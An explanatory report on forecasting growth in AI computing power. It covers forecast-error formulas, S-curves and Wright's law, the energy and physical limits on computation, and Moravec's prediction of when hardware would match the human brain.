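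Beyond that, further growth would require many more chips worldwide. Five years of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would bring the largest training run to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030, more than 3,000 times Grok 4's total. If installed capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it would rise about 390-fold by then, so a run of the same length would need eight times Grok 4's share of the world's AI chips. If capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, the run would need 32 times Grok 4's share.

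Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months from November 2026, it would reach about 6 million by then, so either another company builds a larger site or the growth of the largest sites slows.

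## How forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast

A forecast of computing power becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches, because the effects of unusually good and bad years accumulate and any error in the estimated growth rate compounds. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the combined error and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies. For transistors, the formula gives a 95 percent range after 20 years that runs from about one-fourteenth of the forecast value to about 14 times that value. The formula assumes that the underlying trend continues, and past data are of little help in predicting when a trend will end.

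### Temporary and lasting shocks

Forecasters usually extrapolate a trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost and extending it. This method treats every departure from the line as temporary. If the cost is 20 percent above the line this year, the forecaster expects it to return to the line next year, and the twenty-year forecast barely changes.

Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead. If yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

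yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock nₜ is random and averages zero, and its typical size K is the volatility. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock shifts the cost in every later year. A random walk therefore suits events such as a delay to one generation of chips, which may make all later generations late, while a fixed line suits measurement errors, which don't carry over to the next year's figure.

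The size of the forecast error depends heavily on whether yearly shocks to costs are temporary or permanent. Suppose 38 years of costs scatter around a fixed trend line by a typical 0.24 in the natural logarithm, or about 27 percent. The 95 percent band for a forecast then extends by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction after 20 years and 2 after 50. If yearly shocks of the same size instead shift costs permanently, as in a random walk, the factors are about 14 and 160. Most of the data series were too short for Farmer and Lafond to test directly which model was right, but the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the first few years.

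### The error formula

A forecaster with m yearly changes in cost estimates the drift, μ̂, as their average. This equals the total change divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the record, and an unusual cost in either year distorts it.

The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τμ̂. The true value will be today's value plus τμ plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives

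error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ)

If the shocks are independent, their variances add. Each new shock has variance K², so τ of them have variance K²τ. The average of m past changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Therefore

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. Good and bad years partly cancel, so on its own this term makes the typical error grow only with the square root of time. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, which pushes the forecast in the same direction every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast is as long as the record behind it, and the τ²/m term is larger for longer forecasts.

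### How the formula did on past data

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Most were chemicals, but the set also included computer hardware, energy, household goods and food. For each technology, they took a past year, estimated the drift from the six annual costs up to that year, and forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by its predicted size to compare errors across technologies and periods.

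The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, which means that a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one. Shocks then cancel less. They added a parameter θ for the fraction of each year's shock that recurs in the next, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors well over nearly the whole 20 years. For long forecasts, this multiplies the variance by about

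(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²) = 1.9

With this correction, the spread of the errors was statistically consistent with the predicted distribution. Without it, the data clearly rejected the model.

The fit is close partly because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the same errors. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25. But adjusting one parameter gives little freedom to fit the errors at 20 different forecast lengths, so the match is still evidence for the formula.

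The choice of technologies is a bigger problem. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 because their full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the 53 that remained, progress over more than 11 years tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

Some evidence also comes from forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that renewable energy costs have since typically stayed within the method's 95 percent bands.

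### Applying the formula to transistors

Farmer and Lafond's data cover 38 years of transistor costs, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Costs therefore fell by an average of 39 percent a year, and the number of transistors a dollar could buy rose by 65 percent a year, close to the 60 percent rule. With this volatility, annual growth should be between about 30 and 110 percent in two years out of three.

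A record of 38 years contains 37 yearly changes. The typical error after 20 years is therefore

0.24 × √(20 + 20²/37) = 1.33

in the logarithm. The 95 percent band extends 1.96 times as far, or 2.61, which is a factor of about 14. The central forecast is that a dollar will buy 22,000 times as many transistors after 20 years, and the band runs from 1,600 to 300,000 times.

| Years ahead | 95% band, independent shocks | 95% band, θ = 0.63 |
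|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 5 | factor of 10 |
| 20 | factor of 14 | factor of 35 |
| 50 | factor of 160 | factor of 1,000 |

The wider band is safer because it matches the errors across all the technologies. It may be too wide for transistors, whose own record gives a θ of only 0.19, but a θ estimated from a single series is unreliable.

At 60 percent a year, computing takes about 11 years to grow by a factor of 160. A forecast that computing will reach a fixed target in 50 years could therefore be wrong by roughly 11 years either way, or 15 with the wider band. More exactly, the narrower band runs from 9 years early to 13 years late, because slower growth also means the shortfall takes longer to make up.

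These figures use the cost of transistors as a stand-in for the cost of compute. The 50-year figures also go far beyond the forecast lengths in the main test. Only one of the 53 series, on milk in the United States, was long enough to check a forecast that far ahead.

### The danger of a short record

Under the same formula, and assuming the same volatility, Moore's 1965 ten-year forecast, based on six years of data, was nearly as uncertain as a 20-year forecast based on 38 years of data.

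A temporary spurt can also look like a trend in a short record. Internet traffic doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, and officials and executives were still quoting this rate years later. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that US traffic had roughly doubled each year before and after the spurt.

Most network companies kept their traffic figures secret, but Odlyzko could still use arithmetic to show that the popular claim that traffic doubled every three months was impossible. At that rate, traffic would have grown 16-fold a year and almost 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, compared with 64-fold if it had doubled once a year. The main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. At the claimed rate, traffic six years later would have been about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users, most of whom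 had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second.

The mistake affected investment. In 2000 the head of Level 3 Communications, a network company, cited the supposed rapid doubling of traffic as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. Odlyzko thought such claims had helped to inflate the bubble in optical networking shares. Capacity on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States was growing by 165 percent a year, while traffic was growing by only 88 percent.

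### When the trend itself breaks

A random walk allows for good and bad years but assumes that the drift never changes. The slowdown in processor speed is a severe test of that assumption. Extending the 17 years of growth before 2003 to 2018 gave a forecast 58 times too high. With the volatility borrowed from transistors, the typical error for such a forecast is

0.24 × √(15 + 15²/17) = 1.28

The natural logarithm of 58 is 4.06, so the shortfall was 3.2 times the typical error. A shortfall that large should happen about once in 1,400 forecasts. With θ = 0.63, the shortfall was 2.4 times the typical error, which should happen about once in 110 forecasts.

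One failure does not refute the formula, particularly when processor speed is well known as an example because it failed. Farmer and Lafond's data also include technologies whose trends changed, so the errors they measured partly reflect such changes. But the formula models the shortfall as random, even though its cause was a limit on heat that engineers could explain.

A trend can also slow even if each of its components keeps changing at the same rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the price of wind turbines fell by about 4 percent a year while the other costs of building a wind farm stayed flat. As turbines make up less of the total, wind power approaches a minimum cost of about $35 per megawatt-hour. The cost of computing would flatten in the same way if chips kept getting cheaper but the buildings that house them did not.

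The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests expecting a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. Under the distribution it assumes, a trend that is T years old has a t / (T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. For processor speed in 2003, that gives a 47 percent chance of a break by 2018, a much better warning than one in 1,400. However, this rule depends only on the trend's age and doesn't estimate how fast growth will be after the trend ends.

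### Why early data cannot reveal an S-curve

Growth that approaches a limit often follows an S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and then flattens. The standard version is the logistic curve,

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y

where L is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. If growth starts at 60 percent a year, it slows as follows:

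| Share of the ceiling reached | Annual growth rate at that point | Years until halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 53% | 4.7 |
| 25% | 42% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 26% | 0 |

A logistic curve that starts out growing 60 percent a year still grows 53 percent a year when it reaches 10 percent of its ceiling. The difference in logarithms is 0.047 a year, about a fifth of the typical yearly shock to transistor costs. With typical shocks of that size, a forecaster would need about 100 years of growth at 53 percent to rule out a true rate of 60 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the curve goes from 10 percent to half of its ceiling in less than five years.

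Better data would not necessarily reveal the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves, also called sigmoids, that grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow down only after that. Before the halfway point, the curves for different ceilings are identical, so no one could tell them apart even with perfect measurements.

Forecasters who fit S-curves to early data tend to put the turning point too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. The true number had passed ten times that by the following year. Waiting for more data makes the fit more reliable, but by then, as *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out, most of the development has already happened.

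In a recent example from AI, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the length of software task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. These lengths had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the results for 15 leading models and found that its inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

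Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error one-twelfth that of METR's exponential. But they had fitted the S-curve directly to the task lengths, while METR had fitted the exponential to their logarithms, so measuring the errors in hours favoured the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative and said that data alone could not rule out either shape. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model landed far above their curve.

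Exponential forecasts of the same quantity have also been too low. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast that the best model's task length would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, although estimates for such long tasks are imprecise.

### When progress depends on production

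Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that progress comes with the calendar. Wright's law ties it to production instead. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost per unit falls by a constant percentage. In logarithms, cost is a straight line in cumulative production:

log cost = constant + ω × log(cumulative production)

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω at −0.849 for transistors, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 44 percent. Cumulative production grew by 79 percent a year, or 0.582 in natural logarithms. Multiplying ω by 0.582 gives a fall of 0.494 a year in the logarithm of cost, almost exactly the 0.498 they measured directly.

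When production grows steadily, Wright's law and a time trend give the same forecast. Fluctuations in production make little difference, because adding up many years of output smooths them out. In tests on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the time trend, even though they gave it the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have.

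Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. When production grows 79 percent a year, the latest year's output makes up 44 percent of all the transistors ever made. If factories held output at that level, cumulative production would rise only 5.4-fold over the next ten years. Transistors would then become about 4 times cheaper by Wright's law, compared with 145 times cheaper by the time trend.

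Slower growth in production can have a smaller effect. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost keeps falling at the past rate. Using Wright's law and plausible limits on how many panels the world installs, they forecast $12 to $15.

It is unclear how far production causes costs to fall, because cheaper products sell better and so lower costs can also increase production. Lafond and colleagues cite research on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience with them, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer describe a study of the Second World War, when governments increased production for reasons unrelated to price. It found that higher demand lowered costs, but that a general trend over time had about as much predictive power.

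If Wright's law does describe a cause, slower growth in spending would also slow the fall in prices. Suppose spending on transistors grows at a continuous rate s and their price falls at a rate c. The number sold then grows at s + c, and in the long run cumulative production does too. Wright's law gives

c = 0.849(s + c), so c = 5.6s

The rates for production and cost imply that spending on transistors grew by about 9 percent a year. If spending grew by only 3 percent, in line with the world economy, the number of transistors a dollar buys would rise by 18 percent a year instead of 65. This result is very sensitive to ω, and a value of −0.9 would give 30 percent. With either value, a forecast that training compute will grow by 53 percent a year after spending levels off would be too optimistic, because it assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving at today's rate of 49 percent a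 year.

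## Physical and energy limits on continued growth

If the computing power of the world's AI chips grew by 60 percent a year and the chips became no more efficient, in about ten years AI would need as much electricity as the world uses today. More efficient chips could delay this by a decade or more. Quantum mechanics and cosmology also set limits, but growth at this rate would take centuries to reach them, and practical obstacles will probably end it long before then.

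Each row of this table shows how far computing could grow if only that limit applied:

| Limit | Possible increase | Years at 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world electricity use, with no gain in efficiency | 120-fold | 10 |
| Efficiency of present chip technology, with no extra power | 207-fold | 11 |
| One transistor per square nanometre of chip | 10,000-fold | 20 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth, with no gain in efficiency | 5.8 million-fold | 33 |
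| Quantum limit on a one-kilogram computer | 10⁴⁰-fold | 196 |
| All the energy a civilisation could ever collect | 10¹²⁰-fold | about 590 |

### Electricity and sunlight

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips would together draw over 10 gigawatts. World electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That averages 3,630 gigawatts, or 363 times as much as the chips. At 60 percent a year, computing grows 363-fold in

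ln 363 / ln 1.6 = 12.5 years

The 10 gigawatts cover only the chips, but data centres also need power for cooling, networking and the rest of each server. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for this and arrived at about 30 gigawatts for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. From that starting point, AI would match today's world electricity use after 10.2 years, in early 2036.

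Actual consumption is lower, because the estimate assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power. The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 terawatt-hours in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Global data centre electricity consumption to reach 565TWh in 2026, says Gartner*. This is an average of 20 gigawatts, excluding cooling. Starting from 20 gigawatts instead of 30 would delay the date by less than a year.

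Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. Over the whole disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, this comes to 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts. If AI's power use grew by 60 percent a year, it would reach that level after 35 years starting from 10 gigawatts, or 33 years starting from 30. Nuclear fusion would not remove this limit for computers on Earth, because nearly all the energy they use turns into heat. Adding as much heat as the Sun supplies would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

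Power companies would struggle to keep up much sooner. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reported that world electricity demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 97 gigawatts. If AI's power use grew by 60 percent a year from 30 gigawatts, it would need another 18 gigawatts in the first year and another 118 in the fifth.

More efficient chips slow the growth in power use. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the best AI chips doubled their calculations per joule every two years. If computing grows by 60 percent a year and efficiency by 40 percent, power use grows by only about 14 percent a year (1.6 / 1.4 = 1.14). AI would then match today's world electricity use after 36 years and all the sunlight reaching Earth after 117, if efficiency could improve for that long. If efficiency improved by 32 percent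 a year, as OpenAI's chips did between 2023 and 2025, AI would match today's world electricity use after 25 years instead of 36.

Growth of 60 percent a year seems possible until 2030 without an extraordinary expansion of the power supply. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25 percent a year. Combined with efficiency gains of 40 percent a year, that would allow computing to grow by about 74 percent a year.

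If the installed capacity of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would require 73 times as much power after five years, even if efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

The main difficulty in the next few years is connecting data centres to the grid. New wind and solar farms take one to five years to build, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Some developers build gas-fired power stations on site instead. The IEA calculates that, to be reliable, these stations need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses. Gas turbines are already in short supply.

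Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, is more optimistic about supply. Electricity costs much less than chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay for the power. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. If current trends continue, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 90 gigawatts of new AI capacity that, according to TechRadar, the IEA expects worldwide before 2030.

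### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Chips cannot become more efficient indefinitely, because destroying information releases heat. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses the information about which pair it received. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere else. It usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

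In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to Markov, an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. But a single operation erases many bits. If it erases about 480, one for each transistor that might switch in a simple 16-bit multiplier, the H100 uses roughly 500,000 times the minimum energy. Closing that gap would allow 28 years of growth at 60 percent a year without using more power.

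### How much better present chips can become

Real chips will probably stop improving well short of Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for CMOS, the standard technology of present chips. They added the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

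Here Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches, C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average length of wire per switch and V the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers might ever build:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of the wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
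| Wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The energy per switch is 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum because a transistor must hold its state reliably despite the random motion of its atoms. The low estimate of switches per operation assumes a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch each time. The high estimate allows for control circuits and more frequent switching. The lower end of the energy range assumes a tenfold improvement in wire capacitance, which has barely changed since 2007.

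With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so improving only the transistors could at most halve the total. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. This is lower than the middle values give, because in many of the draws one of the two energies is unusually high.

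To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Their typical error is a factor of five either way, so the true figure could easily be from 40 to 1,000. At 40 percent a year, chips would use up these gains in 11 to 21 years, with a central estimate of 16.

The whole 207-fold gain still seems available. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts. That is roughly 700 watts per H100 equivalent, the same as an H100 itself draws.

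If chips become G times as efficient before AI reaches an energy limit, the gain delays that limit by ln G / ln 1.6 years. A 207-fold gain delays it by 11 years. AI's power use would then match today's world electricity use after 22 years instead of 10, and the power of all sunlight reaching Earth after 44 years instead of 33.

The estimate may be too optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. By Ho and colleagues' own figures, fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, some 500 times the energy of the calculation itself. Chips save energy by using each fetched number many times, but they cannot avoid fetching altogether.

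It may also be too pessimistic, because it excludes computers that use light or electron spin, wires made of carbon nanotubes, and chips that calculate inside their memory.

Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the chip were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper, a reduction that growth of 60 percent a year would reach in five years. A 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would allow another 11 years of growth at that rate if electricity prices stayed the same.

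The size of atoms leaves more room for growth. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or one for every 10,000 square nanometres. Markov argued that the spacing of atoms would limit even radically new devices to about one per nanometre in each direction. A flat chip of the same size could therefore hold about 10,000 times as many devices as the H100. Manufacturers would reach that limit in 20 years at 60 percent growth a year, but would need more than 130 years at 7 percent, the annual rate for TSMC's latest process.

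### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because each output can come from only one input. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps like this.

The Toffoli gate, which has three inputs, is one suitable building block. It flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged, so a second Toffoli gate can undo the first. A computer built this way accumulates many intermediate results, but it can copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the other bits to their starting values without erasing information. This takes about twice as many steps and needs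 more memory.

A reversible computer also needs different circuits to save energy. An ordinary chip charges its wires abruptly and then lets the charge drain away, which turns the stored energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit charges them gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. The loss per step is roughly proportional to speed, so a circuit running at a tenth of the speed loses about a tenth as much energy. But doing the same work per second then takes ten times as many circuits. At the H100's prices, where the chip costs ten times as much as its electricity, the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity they save.

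According to Lloyd, engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. In 2014, Markov doubted that such circuits would help ordinary chips much, because 30 to 60 percent of a chip's energy goes into wires and the gates that boost their signals. These wires and gates only pass information along, so they are already logically reversible, and reversible logic would not reduce their losses.

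Markov also described superconducting circuits that use less energy than Landauer's limit at 4 kelvin, but engineers had not managed to build large ones. Refrigeration also takes at least 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, which cancels the energy saved by the lower temperature in Landauer's formula.

### The fastest possible kilogram

Even a computer that wasted no energy would have a maximum speed. For each step, some part of it has to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from the first. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least

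t = πħ / 2E

seconds for such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E / πħ steps a second. More processors don't help, because dividing the energy among N of them makes each one N times slower.

The most energy that one kilogram can supply is mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. The maximum speed is then

2 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second

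Lloyd compared this with a computer that performed 10¹⁰ operations a second, a gap of about forty orders of magnitude. At 60 percent a year, closing the gap would take 196 years. Lloyd estimated 250 years because he assumed a doubling every two years. Starting from a modern AI chip, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, shortens the wait by at least 24 years.

A computer at this limit would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be at about 600 million degrees. It would also have to remove its errors, and Lloyd calculated that even with only one error in every ten billion operations, this would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

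Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and could change it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. At 60 percent growth a year, going from 10¹⁰ operations a second to that speed would take 147 years. The machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible, because if every operation erased one bit at room temperature, it would release about 165 times as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth.

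### A limit from the expanding universe

A civilisation could get past the limit on what one kilogram of matter can compute by using more matter, but it cannot reach all the matter in the universe. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated the maximum amount of information any civilisation could process in the entire future.

The expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the universe keeps expanding at a constant exponential rate H, anything farther away than c/H, about 14 billion light years, recedes faster than light and stays out of reach. Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilisation sending out machines at almost the speed of light to convert the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Because the machines must travel out and the radiation must travel back, they can use only matter that is now within half that distance, which is an eighth of the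 volume. Expansion also stretches the returning light, which removes seven eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Allowing for the matter that still slows the expansion would roughly double this figure.

The next step uses the same minimum energy per bit as Landauer's limit. An accelerating universe has faint background radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that would use up energy. At this temperature, processing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules could process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

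Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. They did not show the calculation, but their total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits is about 399 doublings from a single bit, which would take 599 years at 18 months each. If growth starts instead from the world's present stock of AI chips, and each FLOP processes a few hundred bits, growth of 60 percent a year would use up that total in about 430 years.

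This limit depends on how the universe expands in the future, and it is much lower if the acceleration increases over time. Reversible computing might allow more calculation than this limit, since reversible steps aren't subject to the minimum energy use per bit.

### Why distant limits say little about practical computers

In 2014, Markov called the limits of Lloyd and of Krauss and Starkman "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". The chip industry was then projecting in its own roadmap that Moore's law would end in 10 to 20 years for technical and economic reasons. The small gains in transistor density by 2025 suggest that this projection was much closer to the truth. A limit forty orders of magnitude away sets a maximum but gives no reason to expect growth to come close to it.

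Engineers often find ways around limits that seem close. Manufacturers print circuits with light, which blurs any detail much smaller than its wavelength. By the usual formula, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used it for several later generations of chips, down to the one called 14-nanometre. They distorted the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

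Markov found few limits that are both firm and close enough to matter. One limits how quickly many processors can finish a single calculation. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so in t steps a processor on a flat surface can exchange information with at most about t² others. Together they can perform at most about t³ operations in that time. A calculation that takes 10¹² steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat grid, however many processors there are. Stacking them in three dimensions lowers the minimum to about 1,000, but only if engineers can keep adding layers.

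## Predicting human-level AI from the computing power of the brain

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. By late 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips had almost reached the speed he named. But AI has matched human ability unevenly. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics, yet in tests by the research organisation Epoch AI, none of six recent models did the organisation's everyday work to the standard it expects of its staff.

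Forecasts like Moravec's rest on three premises:

- The brain does a certain amount of computation each second.
- Affordable computers will reach that speed by a date that past growth reveals.
- Machines will gain human abilities soon after the hardware exists.

An error in the growth rate or in the estimate of the brain's computing power would change the predicted date. If ability does not follow from hardware, the calculation gives only the date when a computer will match the brain's estimated computing power.

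### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and engineers had written robot vision programs that do similar work. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from the retina to the brain. Each one reports edges or movements in a small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

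1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS. By Moravec's estimate, the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all of it works as hard for its size, matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The multiplier of 100,000 is the weakest step. Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, which is only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count instead of size gives 10¹² instructions a second, which brings the date forward by ten years at 60 percent growth a year. The parts of the brain that handle language or planning may also work quite differently from the retina.

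Moravec supported his figure with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore worth about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a brain estimate ten times higher would have fitted equally well if the fraction were one in 300.

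The date follows from the price of computers. According to Moravec, $1,000 bought a 1-MIPS personal computer in 1990. A 100-million-fold improvement takes 39 years at 60 percent a year, which gives 2029. If performance doubled every year, as it seemed to in the late 1990s, the date would be 2017. Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

He chose a price of $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his estimate for the brain, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to do one person's work. AI developers have since spent far more than $20 million to train a single model, because they can then run many copies of it.

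### Whether the hardware arrived on time

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second. This unit multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each number. For 16-bit numbers, $1,000 therefore bought

1,000 × 1.4 × 10¹² / 16 = 8.75 × 10¹³ operations a second

which is slightly below Moravec's 10¹⁴. Adjusting for inflation puts it above, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025.

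These are peak speeds, and the prices cover only the chip and its module, not the rest of the server. A buyer also can't get $1,000 worth of a chip like the H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025.

The comparison also mixes two units. Moravec counted instructions, many of which do no floating-point arithmetic, whereas the chip figure counts only arithmetic operations. A single instruction on an AI chip can perform thousands of FLOP. For example, multiplying two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers and adding the result to a third takes 16³ = 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. The chip comes near its peak speed only on work like this, and runs much more slowly on programs full of comparisons and decisions.

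The forecast looks much worse when computing power is counted in instructions. Suppose a $1,000 desktop computer has 16 cores, each of which runs 5 billion cycles a second and completes two instructions per cycle. It carries out 1.6 × 10¹¹ instructions a second, about 1/600 of Moravec's target. Deep Blue had a similar gap, since it was worth 3 million MIPS at chess but only about 1,000 MIPS as a general-purpose computer.

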